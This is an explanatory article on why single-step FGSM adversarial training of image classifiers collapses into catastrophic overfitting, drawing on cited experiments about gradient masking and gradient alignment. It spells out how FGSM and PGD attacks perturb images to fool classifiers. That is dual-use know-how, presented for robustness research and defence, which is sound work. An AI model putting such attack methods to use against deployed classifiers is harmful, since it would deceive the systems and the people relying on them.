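# Why FGSM adversarial training overfits to its own attack, and what the network's learned features show

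## Adversarial examples, FGSM and single-step training

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". The most accurate ones are neural networks, but someone with access to a network can make it return a wrong label by altering a picture so slightly that no person would notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The most common defence, adversarial training, makes such pictures during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The version that needs the least computation makes each picture with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and is prone to an abrupt failure called catastrophic overfitting.

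### What an image classifier computes

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list x of 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then typically applies a simple fixed function, most often one that replaces negative values with zero. Just before the last layer the image has become a much shorter list, 512 numbers long in ResNet-18, a network common in this research. These numbers are the penultimate-layer features, written h below. Whatever the network has extracted from the image that can still affect the label is in h, because only one step remains and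 that step is linear. The last layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ for each class k and computes a class score, or logit:

$$z_k = h \cdot w_k$$

(Most networks also add a constant for each class.) The label is the class with the highest score.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reads this geometrically, treating $w_k$ as a template for class k. The squared distance between h and the template is $h \cdot h - 2\,h \cdot w_k + w_k \cdot w_k$, and $h \cdot h$ is the same for every class. So if the templates are about equally long, the class with the highest score is the one whose template is nearest to h.

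Training also needs a number for how wrong the network is on an image with true class y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. It first turns the scores into probabilities and then takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y$$

The loss is about 0.11 when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when it gives 0.1. In each training step, the software runs a batch of images forward through the layers to compute the loss, then works backward to compute the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The optimiser then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the backward pass continues to the input, it also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which is all the information needed for FGSM. This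 gradient shows whether raising each of the image's 3,072 values would raise or lower the loss, and how strongly.

### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

For an image x that the network correctly assigns to class y, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines x + δ as an adversarial example if the network gives its highest score to a class other than y, the distance from x is at most the perturbation budget ε, and x + δ is still a legal image. Distance here nearly always means the largest change to any single input value, written ‖δ‖∞, so an attacker may change all 3,072 values at once if none changes by more than ε.

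Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255 of the range. The standard perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight levels up or down, but much smaller changes can be enough to fool a network. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave to a photograph by perturbing it by no more than the smallest step an eight-bit image can record.

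A classifier is robust at x, in the definition of de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, if its label stays the same for every δ within the budget. That "every" is what makes robustness hard to train for. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it into the training objective itself:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big)$$

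Here θ stands for all the weights and 𝔼 for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation that maximises the loss on one image, which is the problem an attacker faces. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that this worst-case loss is low on average. If an image's worst-case loss is small enough, no attack within the budget can make the network misclassify it. With cross-entropy, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) is small enough, because the true class then has more than half the probability.

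Finding the exact inner maximum for a deep network is NP-hard, so adversarial training approximates it. For each batch, an attack produces a perturbation δ, which is then held fixed during an ordinary weight update on the perturbed images. The justification is Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on experiments, in which the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily when the inner loop used a strong attack.

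### FGSM as the answer to a linear problem

FGSM comes from replacing the loss around x with a straight-line approximation. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Then

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i$$

and the task is to make the sum as large as possible with every $\delta_i$ between −ε and ε. Each term contains only its own $\delta_i$, so each can be settled separately. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is +ε. If it is negative, the best choice is −ε. In both cases the term contributes $\varepsilon |g_i|$. Putting the choices together gives the FGSM perturbation:

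$$\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$$

Only the sign of each $g_i$ matters, so every input value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) gives the same derivation in one line. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) states that the answer is exact when the gradient is constant throughout the box of side 2ε around x.

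Suppose a linear classifier separates two classes of three-pixel images with the weights (2, −1, 0.5), and a positive score means the correct class. For the input (0.4, 0.7, 0.4), the score is 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the classifier is right. Raising the score lowers the loss, so the loss gradient has the signs (−, +, −), the opposite of the weights' signs. With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves the input to (0.3, 0.8, 0.3). The score drops by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, to −0.05, and the prediction flips. No other perturbation that changes each value by at most 0.1 could lower the score further.

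With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is not linear in the margin. In this example it rises from 0.55 to 0.72, passing the 0.69 mark. FGSM still gives the exact worst case, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out for logistic regression, because the loss always rises as the margin falls and the signs of the gradient never change. They trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of FGSM images at a budget of 0.25.

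Small budgets do so much damage because FGSM lowers a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, FGSM moves the score by about 0.96. Random changes of the same size, up or down with equal chance, mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.02.

Deep networks with the usual layers are only piecewise linear. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* relied on the idea that they are close enough to linear for FGSM to work. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a strict form of this idea and rejected it, because images and their FGSM versions lay on different linear pieces and the networks bent more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM is therefore an approximation in deep networks, but these results don't show how bad it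 is, since the gradient may change very little from one piece to the next. Mądry and colleagues found that at small budgets the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to land close to the results of much stronger attacks.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used FGSM in training. Their objective averaged the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images, which they continually regenerated as the network's weights changed. On handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later versions follow the min-max objective and usually train on the perturbed images alone. Single-step adversarial training is any scheme that computes its training perturbations with one gradient step.

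### PGD and the random start

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum more carefully. (The name is a little confusing, since the attack climbs the loss.) It takes a small step of size α in the sign direction, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255, starting each time from a random point within it. Seven steps can move a value by up to 14/255, enough to reach the edge and turn back if the gradient changes sign. PGD with seven or ten steps is called PGD-7 or PGD-10.

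Their evidence that PGD gets close to the maximum loss was indirect. For several images, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies only on gradients.

There is also a halfway form, which keeps the single step but begins from a random point. In the version of Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, the procedure first draws a random shift η, with each value uniform between −ε and ε. It then computes the gradient at x + η, takes one step of size α, and clips the total to the budget:

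$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big)$$

Setting η to zero and α to ε recovers plain FGSM. For a budget of 8/255, Wong and colleagues got the best results with a step of 10/255. When the attack lowers an input value, a random shift of +3 levels followed by this step gives −7. A shift of −5 gives −15, which is clipped to −8. Plain FGSM would give −8 in both cases, so the random start makes the perturbations more varied and, on average, somewhat smaller.

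### What each method costs

Most of the computation in training is forward and backward passes through the network. Ordinary training needs one pair of passes per batch to update the weights. An attack with K steps adds K more pairs, because each step needs a new gradient with respect to the image. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate that K-step PGD training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

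| Training method | Passes to build the perturbation | Passes to update the weights | Total per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM, with or without random start | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PGD-7 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| PGD-10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

Training time rises roughly in line with the number of gradient computations. Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes for one trained with PGD-7, about seven times as long. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared methods using the same network, hardware-independent settings and number of epochs, and measured 1,996 seconds for FGSM training, 1,902 for FGSM with a random start and 6,954 for PGD.

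A factor of three to seven in compute matters little when training one small network, but a great deal with large images or repeated experiments. By 2019, teams had used 53 and 128 GPUs to train robust networks with multi-step attacks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Wong and colleagues combined the random start with standard tricks for fast training, and in six minutes trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 45% accuracy against PGD. Researchers still usually study single-step methods because multi-step training takes more compute, and *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) opens with this reason.

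### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. FGSM accuracy and PGD accuracy are the shares it labels correctly after that attack perturbs each image using the network's own gradients. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so both are upper bounds on true robustness, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound.

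The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The network that Shafahi and colleagues trained without adversarial examples had 95.01% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD-20. Many papers report a stronger test, PGD-50-10, which runs fifty steps from each of ten random starts and counts the network as correct on an image only if all ten runs fail.

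Even a long PGD run can overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein traced this to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the probability of the true class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. They showed this on one published defence, where dividing the class scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. When a network's gradients mislead attacks in this way, it is called gradient masking.

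Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss unaffected by rescaling the scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches and uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 published models and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

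*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack remains the standard test on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. For networks without masked gradients, the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack is often modest. Pan and Yao's PGD-trained network, a small one trained without extra data, had 48.4% accuracy under PGD-10, 46.3% under PGD-50 and 44.3% under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the strongest CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at a budget of 8/255 reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

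## What catastrophic overfitting looks like

A network in single-step adversarial training can lose all its robustness to PGD within one epoch (one pass through the training images). This looks like progress in an ordinary training log, because clean accuracy holds steady or improves while accuracy against FGSM rises steeply. For several years researchers saw only the end result, a finished network that resisted FGSM but not stronger attacks, and many concluded that FGSM training did not work.

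### Early reports and the name

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), an FGSM-trained network had 76.6% accuracy on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images at a budget of 8/255. The paper calls this label leaking, because FGSM uses the true label to build the perturbation, which can then reveal the label. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramer, Kurakin and colleagues concluded that single-step training converges to a degenerate solution, in which small kinks in the loss near each image make FGSM's linear approximation inaccurate. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training worked only for small budgets. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), most researchers came to believe that FGSM training could not give strong robustness.

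Wong and colleagues reopened the question in 2020 by asking why a related method, "free" adversarial training, produced robust networks when FGSM training did not. Free training repeats each batch several times, uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and starts each perturbation from the previous one. They suspected that the nonzero starting point made the difference. To test this, they trained CIFAR-10 networks for 30 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

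| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from zero, training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

You can't tell from clean accuracy which of these networks failed. The learning curves show that the network that ended at 0% robust accuracy had been reasonably robust earlier in training, then lost its robustness over a couple of epochs. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it may explain why earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed.

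They also found a way to detect catastrophic overfitting with little extra computation. At the end of each epoch, they ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images and stopped training if accuracy against the attack suddenly fell. This recovers the earlier, still robust network, but with lower clean accuracy because training ends too soon.

FGSM training that avoids the collapse gives real robustness. Wong and colleagues tested small networks for handwritten digits with exact verification, which can prove that no perturbation within a budget changes the predicted label. At a budget of 0.1, it certified 96.8% of test images for the network trained with random-start FGSM and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD.

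### One run, epoch by epoch

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and took every measurement on test images. The method worked as intended for more than twenty epochs. Until the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step was finding perturbations nearly as damaging as those PGD found in many steps.

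Around epoch 23, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Random guessing would get 10% right, so 0.0% means that PGD could find a working perturbation for practically every test image. The FGSM accuracy is also suspiciously high, since Mądry and colleagues' robust network scored only 56.1% under FGSM. It is about what Wong and colleagues' failed networks scored on clean images, because FGSM perturbations had almost stopped doing harm. In the same epoch, gradient alignment, which measures how close the loss is to linear around an image, fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

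The collapse is faster than an epoch-by-epoch plot suggests. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated the experiment with checkpoints every 25 batches and found that robust accuracy fell over about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch, while clean accuracy kept rising. Teymourian and colleagues note that most single-step methods cannot recover once robust accuracy has dropped.

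### What the network has overfitted to

Catastrophic overfitting differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images and worse on new ones. The jump to 86.7% was on test images, and *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) recorded the same sudden rise on training and test images together. Wong and colleagues defined the failure by a drop in PGD robustness to 0% on the training data. What the network has learned carries over to new images but fails against other attacks, so Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe it as overfitting to the weaker attack.

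A network that has overfitted to FGSM may resist it only at certain perturbation sizes. Teymourian and colleagues attacked a failed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM perturbations of many sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They also tried negative sizes, which move the image in the opposite direction and should make it easier to classify if the loss is linear. Accuracy was high at −2/255 but dropped sharply at −6/255. They call this pattern epsilon overfitting.

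In a histogram by Wong and colleagues, PGD perturbations against a healthy network were mostly near the edge of the perturbation budget, while those against a catastrophically overfit network were more often between zero and the edge. FGSM without a random start never produces those intermediate values during training.

Other single-step attacks can also stop finding the network's mistakes during training, but the way they stop depends on the attack. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained networks on a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. These networks also collapsed. Larger perturbations remained more effective than smaller ones, but one-step DeepFool began to produce perturbations that were too small to work.

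### Robust overfitting is a different failure

The three researchers who named catastrophic overfitting also described a second failure, which they called robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD for 200 epochs. Its accuracy on test images under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning rate cut at epoch 100 and ended at 48.6%, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They found robust overfitting on every dataset they tried. Accuracy under attack fell by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 22.8 points on ImageNet with a perturbation size of 4/255.

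| | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Usually within an epoch | Gradual, over many epochs |
| Accuracy on test images under the training attack | Jumps | Declines |
| Visible on training images | Yes, with a stronger attack | No |
| Seen in PGD-10 training | Not in these experiments | Yes |

Robust overfitting is thus much closer to overfitting in the usual sense. It can also occur in FGSM training without catastrophic overfitting. When Rice and colleagues used a random start and reduced the FGSM step to 7/255, catastrophic overfitting did not occur, but accuracy under PGD still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a training penalty that keeps the loss close to linear. Their networks trained for 200 epochs without catastrophic overfitting, but training beyond 30 epochs made them slightly less robust.

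### A working criterion

Most papers identify catastrophic overfitting by eye, from a cliff in a plot. Pan wrote down a rule that anyone can apply to a saved training log. It uses accuracy on a validation set, 1,000 images held back from training, and requires three things:

- PGD-10 accuracy drops by more than 30 points in one epoch.
- It stays below 10% for the following three epochs.
- FGSM accuracy remains above 30% throughout.

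The size of the drop distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, which lowered the robust accuracy of Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about eight points over a hundred epochs. The three-epoch condition excludes brief dips, and the FGSM condition excludes runs in which training has failed and the network classifies nothing well.

The thresholds suit CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and do not transfer easily. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, FGSM-trained networks reached only about 21% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-100, even at their best validation checkpoint. Accuracy that starts at 21% cannot fall by 30 points, so on harder datasets the rule would need to use a relative drop instead of an absolute one.

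A network can also fail in a way that PGD-10 does not detect. Pan reports one run in which validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high after the network had lost its robustness on the test set. ELLE, a method that penalises departures from local linearity, is a likely example in the benchmark. Over three runs, its mean accuracy was 50.7% under PGD-10, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce the AutoAttack figures. Pan and Yao take the spread as a sign of susceptibility to catastrophic overfitting.

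The benchmark also shows why published scores for FGSM training disagree so much. It keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on the validation set, so plain FGSM training gets 37.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. A paper that evaluates the final weights of a collapsed run will report a figure near zero for the same method.

### When it happens

The perturbation budget has the clearest effect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained CIFAR-10 networks at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255, with five random seeds each. On ImageNet, they and Wong and colleagues trained for only 15 epochs, whereas Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba trained a Swin transformer for 100 epochs in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024). Most of this research uses convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. A transformer instead divides the image into patches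 and learns which patches to relate to one another.

| Images and network | Training attack | Epochs | No collapse | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FGSM | 30 | Up to 6/255 | Above 6/255 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FGSM with random start | 30 | Up to 9/255 | From 10/255 |
| ImageNet, convolutional | FGSM | 15 | 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 | None seen |
| ImageNet, convolutional | FGSM with random start | 15 | 2/255, 4/255 | 6/255 |
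| ImageNet, Swin transformer | FGSM with random start | 100 | Not tested | 4/255 |

The random start therefore moves the limit on CIFAR-10 without removing it. The margin is narrower on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where the methods that Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared performed about equally well only up to 4/255. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a collapse on CIFAR-100 much like the one on CIFAR-10.

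With a random start and a budget of 8/255, Wong and colleagues got their best result with a step of 10/255, but steps larger than 11/255 ended at 0% PGD accuracy. Training without a random start is just as sensitive to step size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that cutting the plain FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, a single brightness level, raised PGD accuracy from 36.4% to 45.4%, even though they had stopped both sets of runs early to limit the damage.

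**Training length.** A setting that avoids catastrophic overfitting in a short run can still lead to it in a longer one. Wong and colleagues trained for 30 epochs with a step size of 10/255 without a collapse, but Rice and colleagues found that the same step size eventually led to one when they trained to convergence on a different learning-rate schedule. Plain FGSM training at 8/255 collapsed around epoch 13 for Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, between epochs 19 and 21 for Pan's three seeds, and around epoch 23 for Andriushchenko and Flammarion. Their schedules differed, and Wong and colleagues list the learning-rate schedule among the choices that make a collapse more likely.

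**ImageNet and transformers.** FGSM training can collapse on ImageNet at 4/255, one of the usual budgets, although 15-epoch runs once suggested otherwise. In those runs, Wong and colleagues' networks kept 43.4% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255. The Swin transformer collapsed at 4/255 just after epoch 43, and at epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.78% under a hundred-step PGD attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the collapse to longer training, which is plausible, but their network also had a different architecture and started from pretrained weights, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

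At 6/255, the random-start version lost its robustness after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the order on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with several seeds, so the reversal may be due to chance.

Salmani, Dehghanpour and colleagues (2023) found in *Blacksmith* that several methods that prevent catastrophic overfitting in convolutional networks do poorly on vision transformers.

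**Network size.** *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the collapse is harder to prevent in larger networks. On a large WideResNet, one remedy kept 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two others kept only 20% to 30%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the same collapse at 10/255 in a network with one layer and four filters, so a large network is not necessary.

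Catastrophic overfitting can also occur beyond single-step training. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, two-step PGD training and free training collapsed too, though at higher budgets than FGSM. Training with PGD-10 still gave 30.65% accuracy at 16/255. More steps seem to raise the budget at which training collapses, and ten were enough to prevent collapse over the range of budgets they tested.

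Near the point where catastrophic overfitting begins, runs with identical settings but different random seeds can either stay robust or collapse. Wong and colleagues trained digit classifiers with Tramer and colleagues' older form of random start, using ten seeds. Robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36.1 points, so some runs stayed robust and others lost nearly all their robustness. Pan found that even adding measurements during training changes which seeds collapse, because the measurements alter the sequence of random numbers.

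## The view that FGSM fails because the loss surface bends

FGSM is the best possible attack if the loss is linear around the image. The oldest explanation of catastrophic overfitting is that training makes the loss nonlinear there. In single-step training, each weight update lowers the loss only at the point where the attack lands. Becoming robust lowers that loss, but so does bending the loss surface so that the gradient at the image leads to a harmless point while harmful points remain elsewhere within the budget. On this view, catastrophic overfitting occurs when training no longer removes the harmful points and only makes FGSM miss them.

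In an example with invented numbers, the loss for one image along the FGSM direction is 0.5 at the image itself, 3.0 at a distance of 3/255 and 0.2 at 8/255. These losses correspond to probabilities of 0.61, 0.05 and 0.82 for the true class. The gradient at the image points uphill, and a straight line through the first two losses would reach about 7.2 at 8/255. FGSM jumps to 8/255, but the loss there is only 0.2, lower than on the clean image, so the weight update has almost nothing to correct. PGD with steps of 1/255 climbs for three steps and finds the loss of 3.0, then stays close to the peak because the gradient points back whenever it steps past. The network labels this image correctly under FGSM and wrongly under PGD, and more training on the point at 8/255 will do little to lower the peak.

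### Two ways to a low training loss

Tramer and colleagues put the argument formally in 2017, before the failure had a name. Single-step training replaces the worst-case loss in the min-max objective with the loss at the point the attack returns. They argued that for a sufficiently flexible network, at least two very different solutions minimise this substitute. In a robust solution, no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much:

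$$L(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx 0$$

In a degenerate solution, the attack's output has a low loss and some other point within the budget has a high one:

$$L(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta)$$

The network's weights determine both how it labels the perturbed image and the gradient that produces the perturbation. Training can therefore lower the loss by labeling perturbed images more accurately or by making the perturbations weaker. Tramer and colleagues compared weakening the perturbations to reward hacking, where an agent scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

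Their main test case was the Inception v3 network from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, which had been trained on ImageNet with single-step perturbations of up to 16/256. These perturbations came from a variant of FGSM that moves the image toward the class with the lowest predicted probability. They compared this network with an ordinary Inception v3 under several attacks.

| Attack at 16/256 | Error, ordinary network | Error, single-step-trained network |
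|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, gradient of another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

A gradient borrowed from another network did more damage to the trained network than its own gradient, which had almost no effect. For the ordinary network, the borrowed gradient was much weaker than its own. A random step of half the budget followed by one gradient step also did more damage to the trained network than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the image was a worse direction for the first step than a random one.

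The perturbations had also become weaker. Those from the adversarially trained network gave an undefended Inception v4 an error of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for those from the ordinary Inception v3. If the network had only learned to resist its own perturbations, they would still work as well on other networks, so this is good evidence that training had damaged the attack itself.

### Gradient masking

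This is an unusual case of gradient masking because the gradients are large, whereas those in Croce and Hein's example had rounded to zero. A check for vanishing gradients would therefore not detect it. Tramer and colleagues measured an average gradient norm of 0.17 for the single-step-trained network and 0.10 for the ordinary one. Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, followed a CIFAR-10 network batch by batch through its collapse and saw the squared gradient norm peak at about 35 times its earlier value.

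The table suggests better checks. If perturbations from another network, or an attack that begins at a random point, do more harm than the network's own gradient at the image, the gradient is probably masked. Attacks that use no gradients, such as Square Attack, can also reveal masking. Masking still misleads researchers working on defences unrelated to FGSM. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) showed that Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that combines a network's intermediate representations at several image resolutions, was not robust. It had withstood several state-of-the-art attacks, and the perturbations against it resembled the attacker's target class, which looked like further evidence of robustness.

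### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned the idea of a bent loss surface into a number. FGSM gives the exact worst case when the gradient is the same throughout the box around the image, so they compared the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point η in the box:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\;\eta \sim U([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d)} \Big[ \cos\big( \nabla_x L(x,y),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y) \big) \Big]$$

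Here d is the number of input values, and the cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The measure depends only on the gradients' directions, so the growth in gradient size that accompanies the collapse does not affect it.

The cosine between gradients in their CIFAR-10 network started at about 0.85 and had reached 0.95 before the collapse, when it fell to 0.05, so the gradients went from nearly parallel to nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time, so the two attacks stopped moving images in similar directions.

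A sudden drop in alignment is the warning sign of collapse, since a slow decline is normal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a slow decline without a collapse in PGD training on CIFAR-10 and in FGSM training on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255.

FGSM training can work because successful adversarial training keeps the loss surface fairly flat. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) found that adversarial training produced a smoother loss surface than ordinary training, and that simple attacks on the resulting networks did nearly as well as complex ones. Training on strong perturbations flattens the surface, which keeps single-step perturbations strong.

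Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that in a one-layer convolutional network with random weights, no bias terms, and very many filters and image patches, alignment is at least 0.5 whatever the budget. At the usual small budgets, their bound is close to 1. Low alignment therefore develops during training.

### One filter that bends a small network

How this happens is easiest to see in a network small enough to inspect by hand. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a single convolutional layer of four 3-by-3 filters, followed directly by the output layer, with FGSM at 10/255. Around epoch 6, the network collapsed in the same way as a ResNet.

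One of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours. In smooth areas of an image these differences are tiny, so a little random noise can greatly change the filter's output. From then on, this filter kept its direction while its size and outgoing weights grew, unlike those of the other three. When the researchers set it to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

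Their formula for a network with one filter shows why noise sensitivity destroys alignment. The layer passes a patch's value on only when it is positive. Let $a_i$ be 1 if patch i is active in the clean image and 0 otherwise, let $b_i$ be the same for the noisy image, and let $u_i$ be the patch's outgoing weight. Then

$$\cos = \frac{\sum_i u_i^2\, a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\, a_i}\;\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\, b_i}}$$

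On clean images the Laplace-like filter gave mostly negative values, so few patches were active. With noise, nearly half of all patches became active. Suppose there are 900 patches with equal weights, 9 active in the clean image and 450 in the noisy one, including the same 9. The cosine is 9 / √(9 × 450), or about 0.14, even though no patch has switched off. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 0.12 in the four-filter network after its collapse.

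The experiment shows that a single filter can be enough to cause the failure, but large networks may not fail in the same way. When the researchers looked for specific filters responsible for it in deep networks, they could not identify any.

### Why a random start helps

A random start makes the perturbations more varied and shorter on average, and Wong and colleagues attributed the benefit to the variety. Plain FGSM produces only corners of the box, where every value is +ε or −ε, while a random start also produces points in the interior.

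Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by removing the interior points from PGD training. They ran ten-step PGD as usual, then pushed each finished perturbation to a corner before training on it. Over five seeds at 8/255, the networks reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM training without early stopping. FGSM and the modified PGD both trained only on corners, but the modified PGD used ten gradients to choose each corner, where FGSM used one.

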